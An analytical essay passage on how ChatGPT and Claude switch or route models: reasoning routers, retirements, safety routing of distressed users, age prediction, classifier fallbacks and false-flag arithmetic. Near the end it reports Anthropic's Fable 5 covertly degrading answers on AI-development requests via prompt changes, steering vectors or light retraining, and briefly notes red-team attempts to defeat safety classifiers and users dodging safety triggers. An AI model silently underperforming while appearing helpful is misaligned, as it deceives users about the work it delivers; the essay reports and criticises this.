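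The Plus figures are more informative because Plus subscribers could already choose o3 before August and were paying for access to it, yet only 7% of them used a reasoning model on a typical day. That share more than tripled once ChatGPT began choosing for them, which fits the research on defaults.

The router may not be the only reason more people used reasoning models. Many people were trying a new model that week, OpenAI was raising the limits, and "GPT-5 Thinking" is a clearer name than "o3". Altman's figures don't separate people whom the router moved to a reasoning model from people who selected one themselves.

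The figures also don't show whether answers improved. To find out, OpenAI could have given the router to a random half of its users and had specialists mark a sample of answers from both halves. There is some reason to expect an improvement, since GPT-5's reasoning model did much better than its fast model on hard health conversations. But people with such questions benefited only if the router classified the questions as hard. A router that used the extra reasoning on school sums and left questions about medicines to the fast model could have produced the same usage figures.

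Even with the router, 93% of free users didn't get a reasoning model on a given day, and the figures don't show how many of them needed one.

### Why free users lost the router

When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, it stopped automatically sending Free and Go users' harder questions to a reasoning model. These users now got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI said it made the change "to maximize choice". This explanation is weak, because OpenAI said in the same announcement that people could "still" select Thinking. The change added no option, and it took one away from anyone who liked having ChatGPT decide.

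OpenAI told the magazine WIRED that it made the change because feedback showed Free and Go users preferred the standard chat. WIRED's reporting, which The Decoder summarises, also points to a commercial motive. A source familiar with the matter said the router had reduced how many people used ChatGPT each day, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. Reasoning also costs OpenAI more, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presented the change as a way to save money.

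These explanations are compatible. Someone who dislikes waiting may say they prefer the ordinary chat, and may also use ChatGPT less when it becomes slower. The claim about daily use comes from one unnamed source and includes no figures, but there is other evidence that people were impatient. In September 2025 OpenAI had already reduced the default thinking time for Plus subscribers, after some users said that GPT-5 Thinking took longer than they would like. The role of cost is harder to judge because OpenAI published no figures on it, although a company has an obvious reason to limit the cost of answers that nobody pays for.

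People notice a delay more easily than a mistake, so a preference for quick answers doesn't show that those answers were good enough. The company could have measured real dissatisfaction with the router and still made some answers worse by removing it.

The Decoder argues that OpenAI should have taught people that slower answers are often better. That would help some users, but they would still have to recognise which of their questions were hard. Shortening the wait may be more useful. Since October 2026, GPT-6 has been able to start answering while it is still thinking and add more when it finishes. If this works well, people can get a quick reply as well as the slower one, though they might stop reading before the important part arrives.

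OpenAI hasn't said how many free users kept using a reasoning model after December. If the research on defaults is a guide, most free users stayed with Instant, and the share using a reasoning model probably fell back towards the earlier figure of under 1%.

How much they lost depended on how good the fast model was, and fast models were improving. A month before the change, OpenAI had introduced GPT-5.1 Instant, which could do a little reasoning on harder questions and so already did part of the router's job. In August 2026 OpenAI reported an internal test on financial, medical and legal questions that required factual detail. For every 100 answers with a factual error from GPT-5.5 Instant, there were about 38 from GPT-5.6 Luna, the new free model, and 32 from GPT-5.6 Sol, the version for subscribers. On that test, free users gained far more from the switch to Luna than they would have gained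 from a further switch to Sol.

The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* was less positive, because smaller models generally make more mistakes. It cited a case where the previous Instant model got a data analysis completely wrong, unlike the larger reasoning model. It also suggested that choosing the right model probably mattered much more than choosing among five reasoning levels. An average over many questions can hide such failures, and a router would be most useful for catching them.

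### Where ChatGPT still chooses automatically

Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching for another nine months, although OpenAI made it less prominent in the menus. On 14 September 2026 the company ended it for them too. The announcement gave no reason, but one may be that GPT-5.6 Sol now produced both quick and reasoned answers for these subscribers, leaving no separate reasoning model to switch to. OpenAI had said when it launched GPT-5 that it wanted to combine the two kinds of model.

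The change may still have left subscribers worse off. In June, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, automatic switches to Thinking didn't count towards the limit on selecting it by hand. If that was still true in September, Plus subscribers lost some reasoning that hadn't counted towards that limit.

| Plan or product | Does it add reasoning or change model to suit the task? |
|---|---|
| Free and Go | No, since 11 December 2025 |
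| Plus and Pro | No, since 14 September 2026 |
| Business | Yes, unless the user changes the setting |
| Enterprise and Edu | Depends on the organisation's settings |
| Dots | Yes, since November 2026 |

This table covers switching for difficult tasks, but not switching for safety or because a user has reached a limit. For Enterprise and Edu, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise models limit* says only that administrators may have controls for automatic routing, and that these controls vary.

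On the Business plan, the setting is called Higher intelligence. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* warns that automatic reasoning can use up a person's reasoning allowance even while the picker shows Instant. An employee could therefore spend a morning in what looks like the fast, virtually unlimited mode and have less reasoning left for a difficult contract that afternoon. The morning's answers may have been better, but the employee didn't choose which questions used the allowance.

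Dots, ChatGPT agents that keep working on a task between conversations, take automatic choice further. OpenAI launched them on 29 September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra as their only model. In November, Thibault Sottiaux, who works on ChatGPT at OpenAI, announced that they would also use GPT-6.1 Terra and choose a model for each task (Sood, 2026, *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter*). They can also use different models for different parts of one task. For example, a Dot planning a holiday might use Terra to collect hotel prices and Astra to fit the trip into a budget.

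Routing may suit agents better than chat, because people who have left an agent to work don't wait for each step. But they also see less of what it does, and a mistake by one model can affect the work of another. If Terra misread a hotel's cancellation date, Astra could plan the rest of the trip around the wrong date. Jiaxuan You suspected a similar problem in GPT-5, but OpenAI has now disclosed that it divides tasks between models.

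Sottiaux said that Terra was faster, had a more pleasant personality, and would help OpenAI offer Dots to more people. The last point suggests that saving computing power was one of the aims, as it may have been in chat. Sood welcomed the idea but cautioned that it was not yet clear how well it would work.

### Losing a familiar model

Besides routing requests automatically, a company can overrule a user's choice of model by retiring the model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time with 15 days' notice. It gave more notice for later retirements, about a month for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3. By June, OpenAI's general rule was to keep a model for 90 days after releasing its successor.

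Models can still disappear quickly under this rule, because successors arrive often. GPT-5.1 was available in ChatGPT for four months and GPT-5.2 for six. Old conversations continue on a newer model, so someone who returns to a long chat may find that the new replies are different. A user who chooses a model by name avoids the router, but is still moved to another model when the chosen one is retired.

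OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). By 24 November it had set a retirement date for the model, and some users were complaining that the replacement, GPT-6.2, was worse (Blake, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, 2026). In early December OpenAI's help page still listed GPT-5.6 Sol as a choice and said that the introduction of GPT-6 didn't retire older models, so a subscriber who read only that page could easily have missed the retirement date.

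Some evidence suggests that the protest over GPT-4o was partly anger at losing the right to choose. Goldman found that many users resented what they saw as a lack of control, and Platformer argued that the lack of warning had made the loss more painful. Altman admitted that suddenly removing models people relied on in their work had been a mistake.

But people have also objected when they had notice and could choose something else. On 2 August 2025, days before GPT-5 came out, about 200 people in San Francisco held a mock funeral for Claude 3, an older family of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had announced the retirement of three of these models in May, two months before it shut them off, and no router was involved. OpenAI gave 30 days' notice before retiring an old voice mode, but postponed the retirement in September 2025 because some users said the mode was special to them. The people who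 complained about GPT-5.6 also still had a working model picker.

These cases suggest that losing a particular model is enough to upset people, and that losing control or having no warning can make it worse. All three happened together in August 2025, so the cases can't show how much each contributed. A better study would compare people who lost the picker but kept their usual model with people who lost the model but kept the picker. Reddit posts are also a poor sample of ChatGPT's users. The complaint about GPT-4o got 10,000 upvotes, about one for every 70,000 people who used ChatGPT each week.

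Platformer recommended that companies give several months' notice before retiring a model, and said that those that can't offer control should at least show which model is answering. Notice gives people who have built their work around a model time to test a replacement. It probably does less for people who think of the model as a companion, and a picker won't satisfy them unless it includes the old model.

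## Sending emotional conversations to a more cautious model

OpenAI gave subscribers GPT-4o back in August 2025, but by late September GPT-4o was no longer answering all their messages. When a conversation turned emotional, ChatGPT could pass a message to a GPT-5 model that OpenAI considered more careful, whichever model the user had selected. This new safety routing was meant to find a model cautious enough for the person, unlike the router that launched with GPT-5, which was meant to judge how capable a model the question needed.

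### What went wrong before the change

OpenAI was facing a wrongful death lawsuit over a teenage boy who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. A news report republished by BusinessGhana also describes many cases of ChatGPT models agreeing with users' delusions. GPT-4o drew particular criticism for being so agreeable.

In *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged "recent heartbreaking cases" and described some weaknesses in ChatGPT. It might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentioned suicide but break its safety rules many messages later, because parts of its safety training can weaken as a conversation grows. The classifiers that block harmful content sometimes underestimated how serious it was. ChatGPT could also miss danger when the user hadn't requested anything forbidden. OpenAI's example was someone who hasn't slept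 for two nights and says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. A check that looks only for forbidden requests wouldn't flag this message.

OpenAI was already working on an update to GPT-5 for such conversations, but that wouldn't help a subscriber who had selected GPT-4o. Routing could.

### How the switch worked

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) described the plan. When the system detected signs of acute distress, for example, it would send the conversation to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently and had been harder to trick.

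Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described a broader trigger, saying that ChatGPT might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The system decided separately for each message, and the user's chosen model would take over again after a switch. Turley's description covers many more people than the earlier one. For example, someone writing a eulogy for their father is dealing with an emotional topic but probably isn't in acute distress.

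OpenAI soon changed the receiving model too, from GPT-5 Thinking to an updated GPT-5 Instant. It said in its *Model Release Notes* on 3 October that the updated model did just as well on these conversations and would answer them faster.

| Date in 2025 | What could trigger a switch | Which model would answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 September (plan) | Signs of acute distress, for example | A reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking |
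| 28 September (test under way) | Sensitive and emotional topics | A reasoning model or GPT-5 |
| 3 October | Sensitive parts of a conversation, such as signs of acute distress | GPT-5 Instant, if the user had selected Auto or a non-reasoning model |

The October change was sensible if OpenAI's tests were right, because a person in crisis shouldn't have to wait while a model reasons. It also suggests that training a model specifically for these conversations can matter as much as longer reasoning.

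Switching for a single message limits the disruption, but it could also end the extra care too soon. GPT-5 might respond to the person who wants farewell letters and hasn't slept for days by asking how they are. If they answer that they're fine and just want the letter to their sister made shorter, the new message isn't alarming by itself, and the router might switch back to GPT-4o. That would depend on how much of the earlier conversation the router read. OpenAI said its router considered the context, but didn't say how far back it looked.

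### What OpenAI told users and what they found out

OpenAI had said in early September that the routing would begin "soon", but users discovered it before the company announced it had started. Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, dates the discovery to 27 September. Turley confirmed the test the next day and said ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. This helps only people who already suspect a switch, and someone in distress is unlikely to wonder which model is answering.

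Lex examined technical data from 48 exchanges with ChatGPT. The data showed that in some of them, an automatic switcher had replaced the expected model with one called gpt-5-chat-safety. The user had given ChatGPT a persona named Nexus. GPT-5 answered "Distil that last reply for me", but the safety model answered "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me".

This is fairly good evidence that some harmless, affectionate messages triggered the switch, but it doesn't prove Lex's broader claim that any emotional message would do so. The user had built up a relationship with a named persona, and the system may have reacted to that history. We also can't tell from one pair of messages whether the praise, the name or something earlier in the conversation caused the switch. Lex also relied on another AI model, DeepSeek V3.1, to analyse the data.

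In his statement, Turley confirmed that OpenAI was switching models one message at a time over sensitive and emotional topics, but not the name gpt-5-chat-safety or Lex's inference that questions about ChatGPT's own persona triggered the system. The Decoder reported that users had also found what appeared to be a second route, to a model called gpt-5-a-t-mini, for prompts that might be asking for something illegal. This was also an inference from what users could see.

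OpenAI had published its plan for the routing more than three weeks before the discovery, so Lex overstates the case in calling it entirely undocumented at the time. But the plan referred to "acute distress", and readers would not have expected a compliment to change the model.

Some answers later carried a label naming the model used. In an undated post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a user complained of seeing "GPT-5 used" on replies while the picker still showed GPT-4o. The label didn't include a reason, and the user couldn't tell whether OpenAI had substituted the model or mislabelled the answer. In another post, *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a user said that ChatGPT had stayed on GPT-5 whatever they talked about. Support staff reportedly blamed the safety routing test, but the user suspected a bug. If the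 account is accurate, ChatGPT didn't always return to the chosen model.

After GPT-5.1 came out in November, The Decoder reported complaints about answers marked "retried with 5.1 thinking mini". This appears to be a small reasoning model, but OpenAI had said in October that it would send sensitive messages to Instant. The label may have come from the apparent check for illegal requests, since some complaints involved fictional violence in Dungeons & Dragons games. But others involved people venting about work, so OpenAI's October description may have been incomplete or already out of date.

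### How well the more careful models respond

Serious cases are a tiny share of ChatGPT's traffic but involve many people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI counted more than 700 million weekly users at the time, so these shares would be about one million and half a million people.

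More than 170 clinicians contributed to OpenAI's work on these conversations. Psychiatrists and psychologists from this group reviewed over 1,800 responses and compared the October version of GPT-5 with earlier models, including GPT-4o. OpenAI also ran automated tests comparing the October version with the August version.

| Subject of the conversation | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Automated score, August GPT-5 | Automated score, October GPT-5 |
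|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The automated scores probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI built its tests around cases its existing models handled badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The older model was therefore bound to do poorly, and the rise from 27% to 92% doesn't show how much ordinary conversations improved. OpenAI also used the same detailed guidelines to train the model and to track its performance, so a high score shows that the model learned the guidelines but doesn't show that they help people.

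The clinicians' ratings are more convincing, and they cover GPT-4o, the model that many of the annoyed subscribers had chosen. But the percentages are relative reductions, and OpenAI doesn't say how many of GPT-4o's answers the clinicians disliked. If it was 40 in every 100 on suicide and self-harm, a 52% reduction would still leave about 19. The clinicians also agreed with one another on whether an answer was acceptable only 71–77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had tossed coins, so some answers that one specialist would want from a careful model would look wrong to another.

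OpenAI also tested long conversations, the weakness it had admitted in August, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable on a difficult set about suicide and self-harm. On a test of short factual questions, however, the updated model's accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and its rate of invented answers rose from 49% to 52%. These changes are small, but accuracy matters as well as kindness when someone asks how many ibuprofen tablets are too many.

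All these results come from OpenAI, which was facing a lawsuit. An outside team could test them by giving the same conversations to both models and asking clinicians to rate the replies without knowing which model wrote them.

### What nobody seems to have measured

Even a good cautious model can't help someone if the system fails to send it their message. To judge the routing, we would need to know how many people in danger it failed to detect, how many harmless messages it switched, and whether the new answers were better than the ones they replaced. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any of this information.

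OpenAI's estimates from real use come closest to showing whether routing helps. The company reported that unsatisfactory answers fell by about 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it attributed this to "additional safeguards and the improved model" together, so the effect of routing alone is unknown. The estimate also depends on OpenAI finding the relevant conversations. If its system misses an indirect hint at suicide, the estimate may leave out that conversation.

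OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases, because real cases are so rare. Lex's 48 exchanges can't show how common false positives were, because they weren't a random sample of users or messages.

A randomised trial would be hard to justify if it meant leaving people in crisis with a worse model. It would be safer for OpenAI to study past conversations, because nobody in danger would receive an experimental reply. With users' permission, it could take a random sample, have clinicians mark the conversations that needed extra care, and check which of those the system had sent to the more cautious model. It could then have both models answer the same messages again and ask the clinicians to compare the replies.

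### Overriding an adult's choice

People in crisis are badly placed to choose a careful model. They may not know that one exists, and someone with mania may see no reason to want one. Some of GPT-4o's users had chosen it for its warmth and agreeableness, which could be what made it risky when they were unwell. Switching models could save a life when the system is right, and gives the user one reply in a cooler tone when it is wrong. By this reasoning, OpenAI could reasonably accept many false positives for each person it helps.

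But frequent switches do more damage than one odd reply. The forum user who saw the "GPT-5 used" label wrote that the change made creative and emotionally intense conversations flatter and broke their continuity. According to OpenAI (2026), subscribers who wanted GPT-4o back gave creative work as one of their reasons. Fiction and poetry often deal with grief, violence and despair, so a system that switches models when those subjects come up will interrupt these subscribers.

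Paying users also objected that they couldn't turn the routing off. In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching*, Nield quotes one who called the model picker "basically UI theater". Nield compares the experience to watching television with the parental controls locked when there are no children in the house. The comparison is fair for a message of thanks but much weaker for one about suicide, because many adults would want someone to step in if they were in danger, even if they had earlier said they wouldn't.

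Distrust could make the routing less effective, too. Lex's two messages show other users that they might avoid a switch by keeping feelings and names out of the prompt. Users who learn to do this may also stop mentioning how bad they feel, and then no model can respond to it. Fewer people learn this habit when a system switches only for serious danger.

OpenAI's plan of 2 September is therefore easier to defend than the behaviour users reported at the end of the month. In October, Altman made a similar distinction while defending plans to give adults more freedom, saying that OpenAI would treat people in mental health crises "very differently from users who are not" (Storyboard18, *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash*, 2025). That is a reasonable principle, but it depends on a system that can tell the two groups apart. As a compromise, OpenAI could let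 adults opt out of switches triggered by emotional topics, but not those triggered by signs of immediate danger. People could then keep their chosen model for a sad poem, and OpenAI could still act when someone described a plan to kill themselves.

### Whether a notice could do harm

There is a reasonable argument for switching models without telling the user. Someone who has just admitted to thinking about suicide might feel judged if ChatGPT told them it had moved them to a safer model because they seemed distressed. They might also feel that a confidant had passed them to a stranger, and stop writing.

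Switching models without telling the user also has risks. A person who has confided in GPT-4o for months may notice the change of tone and take it as rejection, with no way of knowing that a different model wrote the reply. In one of OpenAI's sample conversations, the user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and putting new ones in their head. Someone with beliefs like these could be very frightened to discover that a company really had been changing which model they were talking to.

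No published study seems to have compared the two. A short label that names the model without describing the user's state, such as "GPT-5 used", probably avoids most of the harm. It could link to an explanation, and it should come after the reply so that the person first reads a question or a phone number. OpenAI could test different wordings with clinicians and people who have recovered from a crisis before showing them to anyone in crisis.

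### What replaced the routing

When OpenAI ended automatic model switching for free users in December 2025, those users also lost the routing that sent conversations showing distress to a more cautious model, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's announcement mentioned only switching for reasoning. The company justified the loss with its own test results. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.2 Instant, the new default, matched or beat reasoning models on most of OpenAI's safety benchmarks, including those for mental health and emotional reliance.

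Free users may have lost very little. Under the October rules, sensitive messages they sent on Auto already went to Instant, and Instant now answered nearly everything. They also couldn't select GPT-4o, which had returned only for paying customers, so the routing still had a purpose on paid plans until OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

By then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, which Fortune (2026) estimates could be about 100,000 people. Many of them disliked GPT-5.2, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards to detect possible health concerns and discourage the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. Building caution into the default model didn't settle the argument about paternalism for these users, because they now met that caution in every conversation instead of only when a message was switched to another model.

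In 2026 OpenAI put more effort into helping the same model recognise danger from context. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, published that May, describes training on warning signs that build up over many messages. It also introduces safety summaries, which are short notes that a separate model writes about earlier signs of serious risk and that ChatGPT can use in a later conversation. If someone talks about wanting to die on Monday and asks on Wednesday how many tablets are dangerous, ChatGPT could use a summary to recognise that the second question needs care. OpenAI says it keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

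In OpenAI's tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases where the user might harm someone else. Across separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses improved by 39% and 52% respectively. The company gave no starting scores, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. A mistake could make ChatGPT more cautious with someone for no apparent reason, and OpenAI didn't say in the announcement whether users can read or correct the summaries. It did find that people had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without them. This approach avoids the broken continuity that users complained about, but it is harder to notice than a switch to another model because a label naming the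 model would not change.

It isn't clear whether ChatGPT still switches distressed subscribers to a different model. In mid-2026, OpenAI let users turn off automatic switching between Instant and Thinking, but its help page didn't explain whether this affected switches made for safety reasons. OpenAI's current page on models mentions extra checks on biological and cybersecurity requests but doesn't mention distress.

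### Treating teenagers differently

OpenAI also adjusts its caution to the user's age. In September 2025, days after the routing came to light, it introduced parental controls that could alert a parent with a linked account if ChatGPT detected signs of acute distress in their child. The company accepted that it would sometimes alarm parents needlessly, but argued that this was better than staying silent. Unlike a change of model, an alert brings in someone who can check on the child in person. It could also make teenagers who are afraid of their parents less willing to talk.

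In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating which accounts belonged to people under 18 (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). Since August, it has put those users, and anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17, in a separate version of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes stronger protections on subjects such as self-harm, violence and eating disorders. The teen version isn't supposed to use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Parents can also receive alerts related to eating disorders.

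The estimate draws on signals such as the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and the age of the account, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. OpenAI admits that the estimate is sometimes wrong. When a new estimate moves an adult's account into the teenage version, the user gets an email and a prompt in ChatGPT. OpenAI is far more open about this change than it was about the distress routing in its first weeks, though the change affects every conversation on the account instead of one message. The adult can reverse it by proving their age, which requires giving a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company that deletes it within seven days.

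OpenAI presents age prediction as a way to treat "adults like adults", and a reliable estimate would let the company relax some restrictions for adults. But age prediction can't replace a check for distress, because a correct estimate would still give the adult version to a 45-year-old who hasn't slept for days.

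## Falling back to a less capable model when a request is flagged

Anthropic built Claude's fallback mainly to protect people other than the user, whereas OpenAI built its distress routing to protect the user. When a request to one of Anthropic's strongest models might help someone attack a computer network or develop a biological weapon, an older model answers instead, because its answer is less likely to give a criminal real help. Most of the users this affects have no such intention.

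### What a Claude user sees

When classifiers flag something in a Fable model's input, Claude's apps re-run the request on an Opus model, show a notice and a label, and leave the model picker on Opus. A user who misses the notice could work with Opus for an hour thinking it was Fable. Switching back to Fable may not help for long, because the flagged text is still in the conversation and the classifiers check it again with the next message.

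Users can also turn off a setting called "Switch models when a message is flagged", according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user decides whether to edit the message or send it to a less capable model. Pausing makes sense for a long programming job, because a second model taking over halfway might not follow the first one's plan. For a quick question, most people would probably rather have an answer from Opus. Automatic switching is the default, so probably few users have seen the pause.

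Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes checks on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 that are similar to Fable's. The table shows which model takes over.

| Subject of the request | Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as writing malware | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology with both good and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
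| Some work on building the most advanced language models | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The last row has no fallback because the concern there is distillation, in which a competitor trains a copy of Claude on its reasoning. Users can still ask Claude why it did something.

Anthropic sets each model's checks according to what the model can do, so a more capable model can have more restrictions. Biology requests to Opus 5 don't trigger a fallback because Anthropic considers it less able than Fable 5 to carry out long, original research. Opus 5.5 is better at biology and has checks like Fable 5's, so someone who moves from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 for a better answer about a toxin may get Opus 5 anyway. Everyday health questions are supposed to stay with the chosen model, so the question about ibuprofen, ramipril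 and a water tablet shouldn't trigger a switch.

### How it works for developers

When a request sent through Claude's API, the interface developers' programs use to call the model, is flagged, it doesn't switch to another model unless the developer has set that up. By default, the API returns what looks like a normal response, with a stop reason of "refusal" and usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio". Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* stresses that this isn't an error, so a program that checks only for errors could show its user an empty reply.

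On most of these models, a developer can let Anthropic choose a fallback model for each category or list up to three in order of preference. The response names the model that answered, but the developer decides whether to show users that name, so they may not know that a switch happened.

Once a conversation has fallen back, the API usually sends its later messages straight to the fallback model for about an hour. This saves the cost of trying the original model, which would probably be blocked again. If a classifier stops a reply while the text is appearing on screen, the fallback model can continue from the text already written, so one answer may come from two models. If the fallback model is overloaded, the API doesn't try it and the refusal stands.

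### Why most flagged requests are harmless

Dangerous requests are so rare that most of the requests flagged by even an accurate classifier are harmless. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a classifier catches 95% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. In a million requests, the results would be roughly as follows.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
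| Flagged | 95 | 5,000 | 5,095 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 994,900 | 994,905 |
| All requests | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

About 98% of the flagged requests are harmless (5,000 ÷ 5,095), even though the classifier is right about 99.5% of all requests. In general, the harmless share of flagged requests is

*f*(1 − *b*) ÷ (*f*(1 − *b*) + *cb*),

where *b* is the share of requests that are dangerous, *c* is the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags.

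Catching every dangerous request would barely change the result, because there are only 100 of them. Reducing *f* would help much more, but a tenfold cut, to 0.05%, would still leave 84% of flagged requests harmless. For half of the flags to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,500 harmless requests.

These rates are invented, and Anthropic hasn't published the real ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives some for a similar system, in which a fast classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity and a slower model then reasons about whether it is dangerous. On a set of difficult examples labelled by experts, the slower model caught 77.8% of the user prompts it was meant to catch, but only 37.1% of its flags on prompts were correct. For the assistant's responses, the figures were 88.8% and 24.1%. It made about 17 wrong flags for every ten right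 ones on prompts, and about 31 for every ten on responses.

Results could be better or worse on ordinary traffic. Dangerous requests are presumably much rarer there than in the test, which would lower the share of flags that are correct. But OpenAI filled the test with borderline cases and examples that had fooled an earlier version, and most ordinary requests are easier to judge. OpenAI says it accepted more wrong flags to miss fewer dangerous requests.

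Checking in two stages can greatly reduce the number of wrong flags. Suppose the first stage sends 90% of the dangerous requests in the example and 2% of the harmless ones to the second stage. The second stage then checks 90 dangerous requests and about 20,000 harmless ones. If it still catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones, it makes about 100 wrong flags instead of 5,000, and only slightly more than half of all flags are wrong. But the system now misses about 14 dangerous requests instead of five. The harmless requests that reach the second stage are also harder to tell apart from dangerous ones, because they are all about security. If the second stage wrongly flags 5% of them, 92% of its flags are wrong.

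This is a good argument for a fallback over a refusal. In the first example, the check flags about 53 harmless requests for every dangerous one it catches. Refusing that many harmless requests would be hard to justify except to prevent the worst dangers. With a fallback, those 53 people still get an answer from Opus, which for many questions is as good as the other model's or nearly so. Because a mistaken flag then does less harm, the company can use a broader check, but it also has less reason to make the check more precise.

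The same arithmetic makes one of Anthropic's billing rules look less fair. Developers pay for blocked requests flagged for biology, advanced AI development or extracting reasoning, even if Claude produced no output. Anthropic says charging for them disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that these categories have its lowest false positive rates. But a false positive rate usually means *f* in the formula, which can be very low even when most flagged requests are harmless. Anthropic doesn't give the share of flagged requests that are harmless, which a customer charged for a blocked request would want to know. The charges are usually tiny. At Fable 5's price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked question of a few hundred words costs less than a cent, but one with 200,000 tokens of files attached costs $2, and the answer from Opus is extra.

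### Fable 5's visible and hidden limits

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It had withheld an earlier model of similar ability from the public because of the risk of misuse, so it gave Fable 5 new classifiers. Requests they flagged as related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation went to Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. Anthropic said it had set the classifiers cautiously so that it could release the model sooner, and that they would sometimes flag harmless requests.

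The cybersecurity checks seem to have worked well against straightforward requests. In Anthropic's tests, which didn't include attempts to evade the checks, they kept Fable from making any progress on hacking tasks. People paid to look for weaknesses spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a general method of defeating the checks, although the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short initial test.

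A fourth set of limits worked differently. They applied to requests about developing the most advanced language models, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train a model across many computers. Fable would still answer these requests, but less well, and the user wouldn't be told. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, reproduced the passage from Anthropic's 319-page system card. It listed three possible methods:

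- changing the prompt before the model reads it
- steering vectors, which push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction
- a light form of retraining that adjusts only a small part of the model.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. In a sentence quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, it also promised that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests", which is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the limits. This was an unusual kind of silent switch, because the model's name stayed the same and only the quality of the answer changed.

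The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives two reasons for having any limits here. Anthropic was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards, and its terms already forbid using Claude to develop competing models. Both reasons may be sincere, but the second is commercial, and Anthropic's instructions for developers describe the same category simply as help with "competing AI models".

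### The objections and the reversal

Researchers and developers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that critics thought a tool should either do what it is asked or make clear to the user that it won't. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it appalling to lose access to a leading model "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate dangers to protect a monopoly. Willison disliked the idea of a model silently corrupting its answers to slow research its maker didn't want.

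Others objected to the restriction itself, whether or not it was hidden. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging everyone else's. He said this would concentrate power without stopping the advance of AI. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, said that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would suffer. His complaint fits the visible biology fallback better than the hidden limits. At the time, Anthropic was sending most biology requests to Opus, whereas it said the hidden limits wouldn't affect the vast majority of coding work.

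The day after the launch, Anthropic told Fortune that it would make these limits visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said, repeating the phrase the company had used in April about Claude Code's lower default effort. Flagged requests about advanced AI development would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as other flagged requests did. Anthropic changed the system card on 11 June and noted the change at the front.

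The reversal addressed the secrecy but not Howard's objection, because outside researchers still get a weaker model for some of this work and Anthropic's own staff presumably don't.

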